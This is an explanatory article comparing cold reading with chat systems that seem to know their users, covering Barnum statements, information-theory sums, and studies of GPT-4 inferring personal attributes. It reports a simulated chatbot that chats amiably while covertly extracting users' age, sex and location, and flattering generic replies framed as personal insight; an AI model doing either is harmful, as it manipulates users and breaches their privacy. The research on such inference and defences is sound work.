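# Cold reading and chat systems that seem to know their users

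## What cold reading is and why it is compared with chat systems

Cold reading is a way of persuading a stranger that the reader knows all about them. Mediums, palm readers and astrologers practise it, some without realising it, and magicians imitate them on stage. The reader begins with no information about the client. He offers statements that would suit almost anyone, makes guesses from dress and speech, watches how the client reacts to each one, and builds on those the client accepts. According to *Cold Reading*, Chris Roe's entry in the Society for Psychical Research's online Psi Encyclopedia, mediums were using the term by 1924 for a customer who walks in "cold", meaning unknown to the fortune-teller.

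Since early 2023, some writers have compared cold reading to conversations with chat systems, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek that answer typed messages in fluent prose. People sometimes leave these conversations feeling that the system understands them or has worked out something they never told it. Cold reading is one explanation for that feeling. Two simpler alternatives are that the system may have drawn a correct conclusion from what the person typed, or may already have had the fact stored.

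### Hyman's account of the technique

The classic description of cold reading comes from Ray Hyman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon who had earned money in his teens by reading palms. *Cold Reading* (Hyman, 1977) defines it as a procedure by which a reader persuades a client he has never met that he "knows all about the client's personality and problems".

Cold reading doesn't require fraud. Hyman did not believe in palmistry when he started, but a few years of satisfied clients convinced him that it worked. A professional mentalist then suggested that he tell some clients the opposite of what their palms indicated, and those readings were just as successful. So a sincere reader with a worthless method can still seem to know his clients, and a chat system could seem to know its users without anyone at the company intending to deceive them.

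Hyman described two kinds of reading, which he later labelled static and dynamic in a 1981 paper. A static reading is a stock speech that the reader gives to every client, perhaps with different versions for young and old clients. Psychologists call its sentences Barnum statements, which sound specific but which most people accept as true of themselves. Bertram Forer found this in the 1940s when he gave a whole class the same character sketch. The reader develops a dynamic reading during the session from the client's appearance and reactions.

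Hyman illustrates the dynamic kind with a story from the magician John Mulholland. In the 1930s a woman of about thirty visited a character reader. She wore expensive jewelry, a wedding band, a cheap black dress and a make of shoe then advertised for people with foot trouble. The reader reasoned that her husband had died recently, that the marriage had been comfortable, that his death had left her without money, and that she now worked on her feet. He then guessed that a man had proposed to her, that she wanted to accept, and that she felt guilty about marrying so soon. He told her to go ahead. This is a magician's anecdote, and people rarely retell the readings that fail. Still, it shows how the reader combined four visible cues with general knowledge of how lives go and a guess at what the client hoped to hear. A journal article, *The cold reading technique* (1988), describes the same process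 as calculated guesses that the reader elaborates according to the client's reaction.

Roe further divides the technique into a hierarchy of strategies. The strategies at the bottom need almost no contact with the client and yield vague material, with both the contact needed and the specificity of the material increasing further up.

- Setting the stage: the reader claims a record of success, asks for the client's cooperation and prepares an excuse for anything that fails to fit.
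- Stock statements: the reader delivers ready-made lines, including oddly specific ones that hold for a great many people, such as owning a garment bought new and never worn.
- Classifying the client: the reader sorts the client by age, sex, dress and speech, and turns to the worries most common in that group.
- Using unspoken feedback: the reader raises a topic in general terms and pursues or drops it depending on a nod, a lean forward or a frown.
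- Fishing: the reader gets the client to supply facts, often with a question phrased as a statement, and later hands them back as insight.
- Hot reading: the reader researches the client beforehand and presents the findings as something perceived on the spot.

Readers switch between these as the session allows. Roe admits that hot reading doesn't quite belong on the list, because a reader who has done research does not come to the client cold. Hyman includes it in his 1977 article, where he mentions directories and an assistant who goes through the client's coat, but he adds that most readers can do without it. The difference between hot and cold reading matters much more for chat systems than for palmists, since many chat systems start a conversation with information about the user already loaded. Roe also warns that people use the term "cold reading" so freely that it may stop explaining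 anything. The warning applies to chatbots too, because calling one a cold reader tells us very little about it if the term covers stock phrases, shrewd inference and stored files alike.

### What a chat model has to work with

Every chat system runs on a large language model, a program that produces text a small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, identifies two sources for what appears in a reply, the model's training and its current context.

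Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers to fit an enormous body of text. From this text the model picks up facts and also patterns, such as which worries are common at each stage of life and which phrases are common in each trade. It has little information about a private individual by name unless a good deal of that person's writing or press coverage is online, but it has a great deal about people like them.

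The context is the text available to the model when it replies. It is held in the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. The guide likens the window to working memory. Messages and replies accumulate there in full until space runs short, when the application may replace earlier turns with a summary. Current flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A remark that the user made two hours ago and has since forgotten is normally still there, word for word, whereas Hyman's readers needed a good memory to keep track of what a client had said.

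Before the user's first message arrives, the provider's software adds text to the context window. Anthropic says that for its programming tool this text includes standing instructions that the user never sees, notes from previous sessions, and details such as the operating system. Chat products with a memory feature also insert notes from past conversations. The system may also look things up on the web or in files while it composes an answer. The reply may not show which of these sources a given sentence drew on.

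In a typed conversation, a chat system can't judge the price of a user's shoes or rings or watch their pupils, as a palmist can. It can still use cues in the text. A cue is any detail of wording, topic, voice or image that makes some fact about a person more or less likely. The system also gets feedback, because the user's next message usually shows whether the last reply seemed right to them. Roe calls readings that rely on what the client says aloud "warm reading", and typed chat is closer to that than to the silent observation he regards as cold reading proper.

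### From Doctor to the LLMentalist

The comparison is much older than ChatGPT. In the same 1977 article, Hyman discussed Doctor, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT that imitated a psychotherapist who mostly paraphrases the patient. Doctor searched each sentence for keywords and rearranged it. If the patient asked whether the program did something, it asked what made the patient think so. When it found no match, it printed a noncommittal phrase such as "Please go on" or went back to an earlier topic. Hyman called it "a primitive cold reader" because it covered its gaps with stock phrases and otherwise returned the patient's own words. Many patients refused to believe that they were not talking to a human. Doctor is a useful baseline because it had no files on anyone and could not infer anything, so any understanding people found in it came from them.

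The current round of comparisons began in February 2023 with Terence Eden's blog post *How much of AI's recent success is due to the Forer Effect?* The journalist Martin Bryant had published a description of himself written by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Eden pointed out that it changes character halfway. The first paragraph is a fair summary of Bryant's public work in technology and media. In the next, Bing wrote that he sometimes makes unfair generalisations and could be more open-minded. Eden invited his readers to try the second description on themselves, and it fits them too. He also asserted, without giving a count, that quite a lot of ChatGPT's output consists of such statements. His one example is better than this generalisation because it shows real information and padding in a single answer, in the same confident tone.

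Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, got the idea from Eden's post. That July he published *The LLMentalist Effect* (Bjarnason, 2023), an essay that compares a stage psychic's routine with a chatbot's, step by step.

| Step | With the psychic | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The audience selects itself | Believers buy most of the tickets | Enthusiasts for AI are likeliest to keep using it |
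| Someone sets the scene | Publicity and ground rules raise hopes and excuse misses | Hype raises hopes; talk of "early days" and "hallucinations" excuses errors |
| The target emerges | The psychic makes a remark towards a whole row, and somebody reacts | Many users take one answer and leave; others start to converse |
| First test | Questions sound specific but suit most people of that type | The reply looks specific to the prompt but is, Bjarnason argues, generic |
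| The loop | Each guess builds on earlier answers, and the client finds the fit | Each reply builds on earlier messages, and the user finds the fit |
| The verdict | The client credits the psychic with powers | The user credits the chatbot with a mind |

Both columns depend on people's habit of judging a description of themselves accurate because it feels right. This habit is called personal validation (Bjarnason writes "subjective validation"). He thinks the resemblance is accidental and suspects that training on human ratings of replies caused it.

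The upper rows of the table are plausible enough, though they would also describe the customers of almost any heavily advertised product. In the fourth row, Bjarnason wrongly infers "statistically generic" from "statistically likely". A psychic's line is generic because it has a high base rate, meaning that it is true of a large share of the population. A chatbot's reply is statistical in a different sense, in that it is a likely continuation of one particular text. If a woman types three paragraphs about a quarrel with her sister over their mother's house, a likely continuation may apply to hardly anyone else alive. Some chatbot replies are generic, but one has to read them to find out which.

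The essay still attracted attention. A year later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended it as a fantastic analysis in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?* In Freethought Blogs' *A psychic's con* (2025), a blogger criticised the essay's rhetoric, objecting that its title primes readers to be sceptical and that some early sentences seem designed to shut off lines of enquiry. One example was the remark that machine intelligence, if real, would be "completely unexplained".

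### Two claims with different fates

Bjarnason's essay makes one claim about reasoning and another about personal attention. The first is that chatbots only appear to reason. In *'The LLMentalist Effect', and other links*, a note announcing the essay, he put their actual intelligence at zero, about the same as a random number generator's.

That is now out of date. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the most famous problem in mathematics.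 The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

The checking matters more here than the fame of the problem. Cold reading needs a client who judges the result by how it feels, whereas a proof checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so goodwill and wishful interpretation can't get a bad step through. Alpöge did put in months of expert guidance, and a defender of Bjarnason might reply that Alpöge supplied the insight and Claude handed it back to him, the way a fortune-teller hands back what the client has let slip. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's Konstantin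 Kakaes, who contrasted this work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. The chatbots of mid-2023 were far weaker, but Bjarnason's claim fails because he based it on the nature of language models, not on the faults of that year's products.

The claim about personal attention is that a reply can seem to be about one user when it would suit nearly anyone. A model's ability to prove theorems has no bearing on this, since a brilliant person can also recite a stock speech, and Hyman considered the best cold readers highly skilled. If anything, a model that reasons well should be better at dynamic reading, because it can infer more from each cue.

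People also continue to report uncanny accuracy. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of fortune-telling with language models on Chinese social media, found that many of the users who took a clear position rated DeepSeek's readings as highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. Some were impressed by a correct mention of a childhood change of school. The study attributes most of this apparent accuracy to general statements, lucky guesses and selective memory. It also notes that people are more eager to post about an astonishing hit than a dull miss, so the posts cannot show how often the readings were right, and the claim of accuracy remains open, unlike the one about reasoning.

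### Three sources of apparent knowledge

A chat system can seem to know something about its user because it made a general statement that happens to fit, because it inferred something from cues in what the user revealed, or because it had prior access, meaning it held data about the user before the conversation started.

It can be hard to tell whether a chat system's remark about a user comes from stored information, an inference or a general guess. Grant Blashki, a doctor in Melbourne, describes an example in *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (2026). He asked an AI assistant about the possible causes of a rash in a child, and it ended a sensible reply by asking whether the child was one of his patients or one of his grandchildren. He was taken aback, because he does have grandchildren. The assistant had a record of them from earlier conversations, but it could have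 asked the same question without one. He had used the phrase "differential diagnosis", which suggests a clinician, and a few more cues to his age would have made grandchildren a reasonable inference. The question could also have been a safe guess, since many older people who ask about a child's rash are asking about a grandchild.

A chat system can also combine stored facts about a user with statements that would suit many people. In October 2024 the programmer Simon Willison compared a flattering account that ChatGPT had given of him with its stored memories, which contained little more than the fact that he had built some open source projects. The praise would have pleased almost any programmer, but the stored data made it look personal.

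The potential harm depends on where the system's apparent knowledge of the user comes from. If a description is merely general, her privacy is intact, but she may trust the system's advice about her marriage or savings because of a description that fits her neighbour equally well. If the system makes inferences about her, it may arrive at something true that she had chosen not to state, such as an illness, or something false that somebody later acts on. If it already had data about her, the concerns are how it got the data and whether she knows about it. A reply that presents a stored fact as a new insight has the form of hot reading, whether or not anyone designed it that way.

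Mistaking the source of a system's knowledge can itself do damage. Hyman advised would-be readers always to seem to know more than they say, because a client who believes the reader knows even one fact he couldn't have learned normally will assume he knows everything and start to confide in him. A user who mistakes a stored note for insight may well do the same, and whatever she then types goes into the context window and perhaps into the stored notes.

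## Statements that fit almost everyone

The best-known evidence for the appeal of Barnum statements comes from Bertram Forer, a psychologist at a Veterans Administration clinic in Los Angeles, who gave his whole class the same character sketch. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes how he told his introductory psychology students about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire on hobbies, reading and secret hopes. The students asked to take it and have their personalities assessed. A week later, each of the 39 received a typed sketch with his or her name on it. Because the class had a quiz that day, Forer could seat the students two places apart, too far to read a neighbour's sketch, without arousing suspicion.

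Forer took most of the sketch's thirteen sentences from a newsstand astrology book. Each student read, for instance, that he was inclined to criticise himself, that he had plenty of unused ability and that security was one of his main goals. The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for a mean of 4.26. Forer then read out the first sentence and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up, and the class started laughing. At least a third of the students wanted copies to try on their friends.

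Forer also had the students mark each sentence true, false or uncertain. On average they accepted about ten of the thirteen, and only two students accepted them all, so at least fourteen of the sixteen perfect scores came from students who did not accept the whole sketch. The harshest critic accepted five sentences and gave the sketch a 2 but the questionnaire a 4. Across the class, ratings of the questionnaire had no significant relation to how many sentences a student accepted. Forer concluded that once a minimum of the description fits, people approve of the whole and then extend their approval to the method behind it. The psychologists Agudo and Matute later exploited this effect with a fake personality report.

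Forer's result has held up, although he had no comparison group and his students had good reason to trust their teacher. Almost thirty years later, Hyman reported that students were still giving the same sketch nearly the same rating. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) lists a dozen studies with the same outcome, though most research on the effect used university students.

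They object to the word "gullibility" in Forer's subtitle. They think people accept many of these sentences because the sentences are true of them, and because they have no other description to compare. That seems right. People aren't foolish to agree that they sometimes doubt their decisions. Their mistake is to then treat their agreement as proof that the test works. Forer compared such statements to saying that a person has two eyes, which is true of nearly everyone and so doesn't help distinguish one person from another.

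### Kinds of stock statement

Barnum statements are named after P. T. Barnum, the circus owner, who supposedly owed his success to having a little something for everybody. Some are vague, such as "you enjoy a certain amount of change and variety," which is true of anyone who enjoys any at all. Others describe what is normal in the client's group, as when a cold reader tells a student that studying isn't always easy.

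Many of these statements are flattering, but Hyman found that flattery works best when mixed with some unflattering statements. In the 1950s he and his students collected statements that at least 80% of Harvard students said were true of themselves. Another group of students rated each statement as desirable or undesirable, and as general or particular to a few people. Hyman then combined the statements into sketches in different proportions. The most acceptable sketches had about three-quarters desirable statements that sounded particular and one-quarter undesirable statements that sounded general, apparently because the undesirable ones made the rest believable.

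A trait-and-opposite pair says that the client has both a quality and its opposite. In Forer's sketch, students read that they were outgoing and sociable at times but wary and reserved at others, and 34 of the 39 accepted this. The pair covers the whole range of behavior, so the client only has to remember one occasion of each kind to agree.

Specific-sounding claims are riskier for the reader, because they can be plainly false. Roe collects examples that manuals for fake psychics present, without much evidence, as likely to be true: the client kept a diary in childhood, has a box of unsorted photographs, or owns medicines long past their date. Susan Blackmore, a British psychologist, surveyed how common such things are by placing a questionnaire of ten statements in the *Daily Telegraph* in March 1994 (Blackmore, 1997, *A Newspaper Survey*). She received 6,238 usable replies. A third of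 the respondents had a scar on the left knee, 27% had been to France in the past year, and 21% had somebody called Jack in the family. Nearly 30% owned a recording of Handel's *Water Music*, a correct guess that would surely impress a client.

A cold reader who makes enough guesses can get some right even when each guess fits few people. Roe cites an observer who counted 72 first names in a single show by the medium Rebecca Rosen. Readers also make trivial predictions during a session, such as that the client will see something in a shop and want to buy it on impulse. If it doesn't happen, the client forgets the prediction.

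### How much a true statement tells

Information theory can measure how little these statements reveal about a person. If a statement is true of a share p of people, learning that it is true of a particular person supplies −log₂(p) bits of information about who that person is. Each bit halves the number of people it could be. A statement true of nine people in ten supplies 0.15 bits, and one true of one person in a thousand supplies about 10. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, uses the same formula to show how few facts it takes to identify somebody. Singling out one person from about 7 billion takes just under 33 bits.

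| Statement | Share of people | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to be self-critical (Forer) | 38 of 39 | 0.04 |
| Sometimes outgoing, sometimes reserved (Forer) | 34 of 39 | 0.2 |
| Has a scar on the left knee (Blackmore) | 34% | 1.6 |
| Has some unrealistic aspirations (Forer) | 12 of 39 | 1.7 |
| Has a Jack in the family (Blackmore) | 21% | 2.2 |
| Dreamed last night of someone not seen for years (Blackmore) | 10% | 3.4 |
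| Is a Capricorn (EFF) | 1 in 12 | 3.6 |
| Was born on 2 January (EFF) | 1 in 365 | 8.5 |

The seven sentences that Forer's students accepted most often give about 0.9 bits of information in total, less than the result of a coin toss. All thirteen give 5.7 bits, and nearly half of that comes from the two that students accepted least, about unrealistic aspirations and sexual adjustment. So a page of character analysis, even if every word is true, does less to identify someone than their birthday does. These sums treat the statements as independent. Statements that overlap add less, just as a star sign adds nothing for someone who already knows the birthday.

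The formula also shows how impressed a client should be by a correct statement. Suppose a reader who really knew the client would certainly get the statement right, while a guesser would get it right with probability p. A correct statement then multiplies the odds that the reader knows something by 1/p. If p is 0.9, the odds rise by about 11%, too little to matter much. If p is 1/1000, they rise a thousandfold, and the client should ask where the information came from.

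The relevant p is the share of people the statement fits among those the speaker could be addressing, given what he can already see. Few people program in Python, but nearly everyone who asks a chatbot to fix their Python code does. A statement that seems to fit few people can therefore still be likely to fit the person addressed.

Guessing in series changes the sum. If each of n independent guesses has a chance p of being right, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Twenty guesses at p = 0.1 produce at least one hit 88% of the time. A client who remembers only the hit will think that she has witnessed a one-in-ten event, worth 3.3 bits. What she has witnessed is one or more hits in twenty tries, which is worth about 0.2. Blackmore's ten statements would do even better. If they were independent, a psychic who recited them to a random respondent would be right at least once 94% of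 the time. (When guesses tend to be right or wrong together, the chance is lower than the formula gives.)

An audience multiplies the number of guesses again. Suppose that each name a medium calls out has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meaning something to any given person. Calling out 72 names to an audience of fifty creates 3,600 chances, and the probability of at least one hit is 97%. The person who gets the hit will think of it as a one-in-a-thousand event, because that was the chance that this particular name would mean something to her.

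### Do people think they are unusual?

Such statements may succeed because people don't realise how ordinary their own circumstances are. Blackmore designed her survey to test this. After marking the ten statements true or false for themselves, respondents estimated how many would be true of the first person they met in the street. If people underrate what they have in common with strangers, these estimates should have been lower than the number of statements they marked true for themselves.

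On average, respondents said that 2.42 of the statements were true of themselves and expected 3.57 to be true of a stranger. Believers in extrasensory perception, 59% of the sample, overestimated by the same margin as non-believers, but they claimed more of the statements for themselves, 2.56 against 2.23. Blackmore noticed that this gap was widest for the statement about a scar, which leaves little room for interpretation, and absent for the one about a relative called Jack. This counts against the possibility that believers read the questions more generously, for example by counting distant relatives as family.

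Her respondents chose to take part and were mostly over 55, so her base rates for *Telegraph* readers in 1994 aren't a reliable guide to chatbot users. The sampling matters less for the comparison between people's answers about themselves and their guesses about others, which did not show the expected illusion.

Dickson and Kelly describe four experiments in which people rated a personality sketch presented as their own as truer of themselves than of people in general. They also report that when Greene asked students directly whether the sketch described them as a unique person, the students said it was accurate but would fit their classmates just as well. In a later experiment by Harris and Greene, students judged a Barnum sketch more accurate than feedback based on their real test results, but less specific to them.

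The presentation probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Blackmore's respondents read the statements in a newspaper quiz, and nobody claimed to have written them about anyone. In the sketch experiments, people believed they were reading their own test results. Hyman reports that a sketch which subjects thought was "generally true for all people" typically scored between 3 and 4 out of 5, while the same sketch scored around 4.5 when the experimenter said it was for them personally. In one of his experiments, half the students thought a sketch came from an astrologer and half thought it came from a new Harvard personality test. Both groups accepted the individual sentences equally, but the astrology group dismissed them as generalities that would fit anyone, while the test group thought it had received an accurate and unique description.

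People can recognize that a statement is commonplace, but they tend not to check when they believe it is about them. A chat system gives that impression without any special setup, because each reply answers one person's message and addresses that person as "you".

### A viral prompt

In October 2024 thousands of people asked ChatGPT what it could tell them about themselves, from all of their interactions, that they might not know. The writer Tom Morgan started the trend by suggesting the prompt in a tweet, according to TechRadar's *New ChatGPT prompt goes viral with Sam Altman's approval* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, reposted the tweet with the words "love this", and a Reddit thread about the prompt gathered 10,000 upvotes. One user reported crying. Another called the answer the best thing anyone had ever said about them. A third had "never thought about it like that"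 when ChatGPT said they had both a desire for control and a desire to let go of it. That answer pairs a trait with its opposite, as Forer's sketch does.

Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, used this prompt and compared the flattering answer with ChatGPT's stored notes about him. There were few notes because he usually kept the memory feature off. Besides his open-source projects, they recorded that he was a Python programmer with a Mac, that he gave talks and consulted on Python, AI and databases, and that he was setting up a test version of a website. The answer had four sentences, and its main phrases can be sorted as follows.

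| Phrase in the answer | Likely source |
|---|---|
| "the data analysis tool" | The notes |
| "the LLM project for terminal utilities" | The notes, almost word for word |
| "blending efficiency with creativity" | Would fit any programmer |
| "solving practical problems in innovative ways" | Would fit any programmer |
| "something you don't fully recognize" | The prompt, which asked for something he might not know |
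| "engineering precision and imaginative problem-solving" | Would fit any programmer; a mild trait-and-opposite pair |
| "technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful" | Would fit any programmer's tools |

Only two phrases in the answer are specific to Willison, and he had supplied both. Few people have written an LLM project for terminal utilities, so by the formula that phrase carries many bits of information, but he already knew all of it. The rest is praise, and the mention of his projects may make it more believable, much as a few good sentences made Forer's questionnaire more believable.

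This sorting is a matter of judgement, because nobody has counted how many programmers would accept the compliments. Researchers could find out by showing programmers Willison's answer as a decoy profile, a description written for somebody else. The prompt is also part of the problem, because it asks for a discovery about the user, which a system can hardly make from half a dozen notes on his software projects. The system could have replied that it had too little information.

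Willison explained that ChatGPT could use only the current conversation, the short stored notes and any standing instructions the user had typed into the settings. Many users misunderstood this, and the words "from all of our interactions" suggest that it had been studying them for months. He advised reading the notes before running the prompt. When he did so, the illusion "instantly fell apart".

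After some annoyed replies on Twitter, he conceded that people who had left the memory on for longer and asked more revealing questions might get a more substantial answer. He also conceded that even a couple of sentences attached to a star sign can prompt useful reflection, because most people find introspection hard. Both points are fair, though the second is as much a defence of horoscopes as of ChatGPT.

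Some answers were unflattering, since users soon began asking ChatGPT to mock them. TechRadar quotes one result about half-finished projects, abandoned goals and a habit of starting on Monday, which would fit many adults. The article's writer called his own result "scarily accurate". It described him demanding an espresso in exactly 1 minute 45 seconds and setting up a camera for a technology review. A stock description is unlikely to include a detail as specific as the espresso time. If that detail was right, it presumably came from something he had typed earlier, so the Barnum effect explains little of its accuracy.

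### One text under three labels

Anecdotes like these can't show how much of the effect comes from the words and how much from the belief that an AI produced them. Lee, Amores and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the stated source in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (2024). They recruited 300 people online and kept 238 after excluding those who gave incomplete responses or failed attention checks. Participants gave the time and place of their birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game with $10,000 of pretend money. They then read three predictions about their future as investors, one supposedly based on astrology, one on the personality test and one on an AI model's analysis.

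All three were fictitious. Lee and colleagues had scripted the predictions in advance, using ChatGPT-4 to vary the wording, and nothing a participant did affected them. The experiment is therefore evidence about what people will believe when they think an AI has analysed them, but not about how generic a chatbot's own descriptions are.

Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. In the examples Lee and colleagues print, the three versions of the prediction differ mainly in their opening lines. The astrology version begins with the Moon and Saturn, the personality version with the Myers-Briggs profile, and the AI version with "the digital echo of your actions". Participants rated each prediction on a seven-point scale for validity, personalization, reliability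 and usefulness.

Text labelled as coming from AI scored 0.66 points higher on validity than text labelled as astrology, after adjustment for the participants' other characteristics, but no higher than text labelled as a personality test. Dickson and Kelly had found much the same in older research, where people accepted a sketch about equally whether they thought a computer or a psychologist had produced it. AI seems to have the credibility of a respectable test, which is considerable given that the text was generic, but there is no sign here that it has more.

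The content made a bigger difference. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the average ratings across all three labels.

| Rating (1 to 7) | Flattering prediction | Unflattering prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personalization | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 |

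People found the fictitious predictions convincing only when they were flattering. The unflattering predictions were rated below 4, the midpoint of the scale, on every measure, so Lee and colleagues go too far in concluding that people generally found the predictions convincing. Flattering predictions were rated higher, with the widest gap on personalization, although neither version contained any personal information.

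Lee and colleagues also emphasize that participants who believed the astrological prediction tended to believe the AI prediction too, a correlation they call "rational superstition". But participants read much the same sentences under different headings, and someone who considers himself a rational investor will agree with a statement that he is one, whoever makes it. Their finding that believers in the paranormal gave the AI predictions higher ratings is better evidence, because it relies on a separate questionnaire. They had expected a more analytical style of thinking to raise belief in the AI predictions in particular, but it made no significant difference.

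It is also unclear whether flattery itself raised the ratings. More people may see themselves as level-headed with money than as impulsive, in which case the kind version had the higher base rate. Dickson and Kelly report the same objection to earlier experiments on flattery. Hyman's Harvard study largely avoids this problem, because at least 80% of students had endorsed each statement in his pool, desirable or not. The proportion of desirable statements still affected how readily students accepted a sketch, though his article gives no figures for the size of the effect.

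## Inferring facts about a user from small cues

In the story Hyman tells from Mulholland, a character reader inferred from a client's ring, cheap black dress and shoes that she was a recent widow considering a proposal of marriage. No stock speech could have worked as well, because very few of his clients can have been in that position, but each inference could have been wrong.

| What the reader had to go on | What he concluded | What else could explain it |
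|---|---|---|
| A woman had come for a reading | She was worried about love or money | Her health, or plain curiosity |
| Black dress, wedding band | Her husband had died recently | She was mourning a parent, or liked black |
| Expensive jewelry | The marriage had been comfortable | She had inherited it, or it was imitation |
| Cheap dress | His death had left her poor | She was thrifty |
| Shoes for foot trouble | She now worked on her feet | She had bad feet |
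| Nothing visible | A man had proposed, and she felt guilty about accepting | Debts, children, a quarrel with her in-laws |

The reader based the last conclusion on his other customers, not on her clothes. Most of the women who came to him wanted to ask about love or money, so he assumed that she did too, and he guessed how the two might be connected in a young widow's life.

Probabilities multiply along a chain of conclusions like this. Suppose each of the first five had an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it were, and the last had a 30% chance. The whole story would then be right about one time in ten. A cold reader can accept those odds because he doesn't have to commit to the whole story at once. If the client looks blank when he mentions a loss, he can turn to her health.

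A conclusion is more certain when several cues point to it. If the woman had also spoken of her husband in the past tense, she would almost certainly have been a widow. A chat system often has many cues to combine, because it may have hundreds of messages whose topics, vocabulary and spelling all suggest where the user lives.

### How much a cue should change a guess

Deriving a fact about a person that the person did not state is known as attribute inference. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the standard for doing it well. It combines the base rate of the fact with how often the cue turns up when the fact is true and when it is false:

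P(fact | cue) = P(cue | fact) × P(fact) / [P(cue | fact) × P(fact) + P(cue | no fact) × P(no fact)]

In an invented example, 34% of a chatbot's users are women, and one technical topic comes up in 10% of women's histories and 30% of men's. Among 1,000 users, the numbers are as follows.

| | Raise the topic | Don't raise it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34 | 306 | 340 |
| Men | 198 | 462 | 660 |

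Of the 232 users who raise the topic, 34 (about 15%) are women, so guessing "male" is right for 85% of them. The other 768 users are 40% women, so "male" is the best single guess for them as well. Someone guessing from this cue alone would therefore call all 1,000 users men, and would be right 66% of the time but wrong about every woman.

More cues can correct this, and the arithmetic is easier with odds. The odds that a user is a woman start at 34 to 66, or about 0.52. The topic is a third as common among women as among men, so it cuts the odds to 0.17. If the same user also raises two subjects that are each four times as common among women, the odds rise sixteenfold to 2.7, a probability of 73%. This assumes the cues are independent, but some, such as skincare and make-up, are not.

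This formula is a way to check a language model's guesses. The model doesn't work through it when it replies, but guesses from patterns in its training text. Hyman told cold readers to learn such patterns by studying statistical abstracts and opinion polls, because a reader who knows a client's age, education, home region and parents' religion can predict with high probability how the client votes.

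### The Reddit study

A very unusual cue can overcome a very low base rate. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about always getting stuck at a junction, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. If one writer in 500 lives there, and people in Melbourne mention hook turns 2,000 times as often as people elsewhere (both figures are invented), the phrase raises the probability that the writer lives in Melbourne from 0.2% to 80%.

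Computer scientists had long trained special-purpose programs to guess an author's age or sex. Staab and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, made the first comprehensive study of what general language models could infer with no such training. They read all 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and, where they could, noted each author's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Then they gave the comments to nine models and compared the models' guesses with their notes.

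GPT-4's first guess matched the notes 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95% of the time. Agreement was highest for sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), and lowest for education (68%) and income (63%). Staab and colleagues estimate that human readers cost about 100 times as much as GPT-4 and took about 240 times as long.

The researchers had no reports from the people who wrote the comments, so they used their own conclusions from the comments as the correct answers. If a researcher and GPT-4 both wrongly assumed a programmer was a man, the study counted GPT-4 as right. The researchers also scored only the labels they felt quite certain about, which left 1,066 of 4,160. The 85% figure is therefore how often GPT-4 matched careful human readers on the quarter of facts those readers could make out, in forums chosen because people reveal such things there. It is not the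 chance that GPT-4 will get any given fact about a Redditor right.

The study's test of anonymization is more telling. A commercial tool stripped the comments of place names, ages, dates, organisations and words such as "husband", and GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. On the facts that the researchers had found easiest to spot, its accuracy fell from 85% to 44%, but on those of medium difficulty it fell only from 78% to 64%. The tool was good at removing statements and much worse at removing cues, such as regional slang. (Staab and colleagues also report a drop of just eight points for the hardest facts, but there were so few of these that the drop amounts to one answer.)

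Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that makes friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn the user's age, sex and home. Testing this on people would have been unethical, so GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal these facts. The chatbot guessed correctly 59% of the time overall and 68% of the time on sex, where random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-4 may give different hints than a person would, so the simulation shows little more than that such a chatbot is feasible.

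Some later research concerns defences. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) alter a text before its author posts it, so that models guess wrongly about the author or decline to guess. They report that this cut the accuracy of open models, whose weights anyone can download, from around 50% to below 5%.

### A thousand ChatGPT histories

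*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used chatbot conversations instead of Reddit comments. It analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers in India (456), Nigeria (206), Brazil (205) and Pakistan (190). Each person's age, gender and country came from a survey and the recruiting platform's records, which are more reliable than a researcher's reading of a profile.

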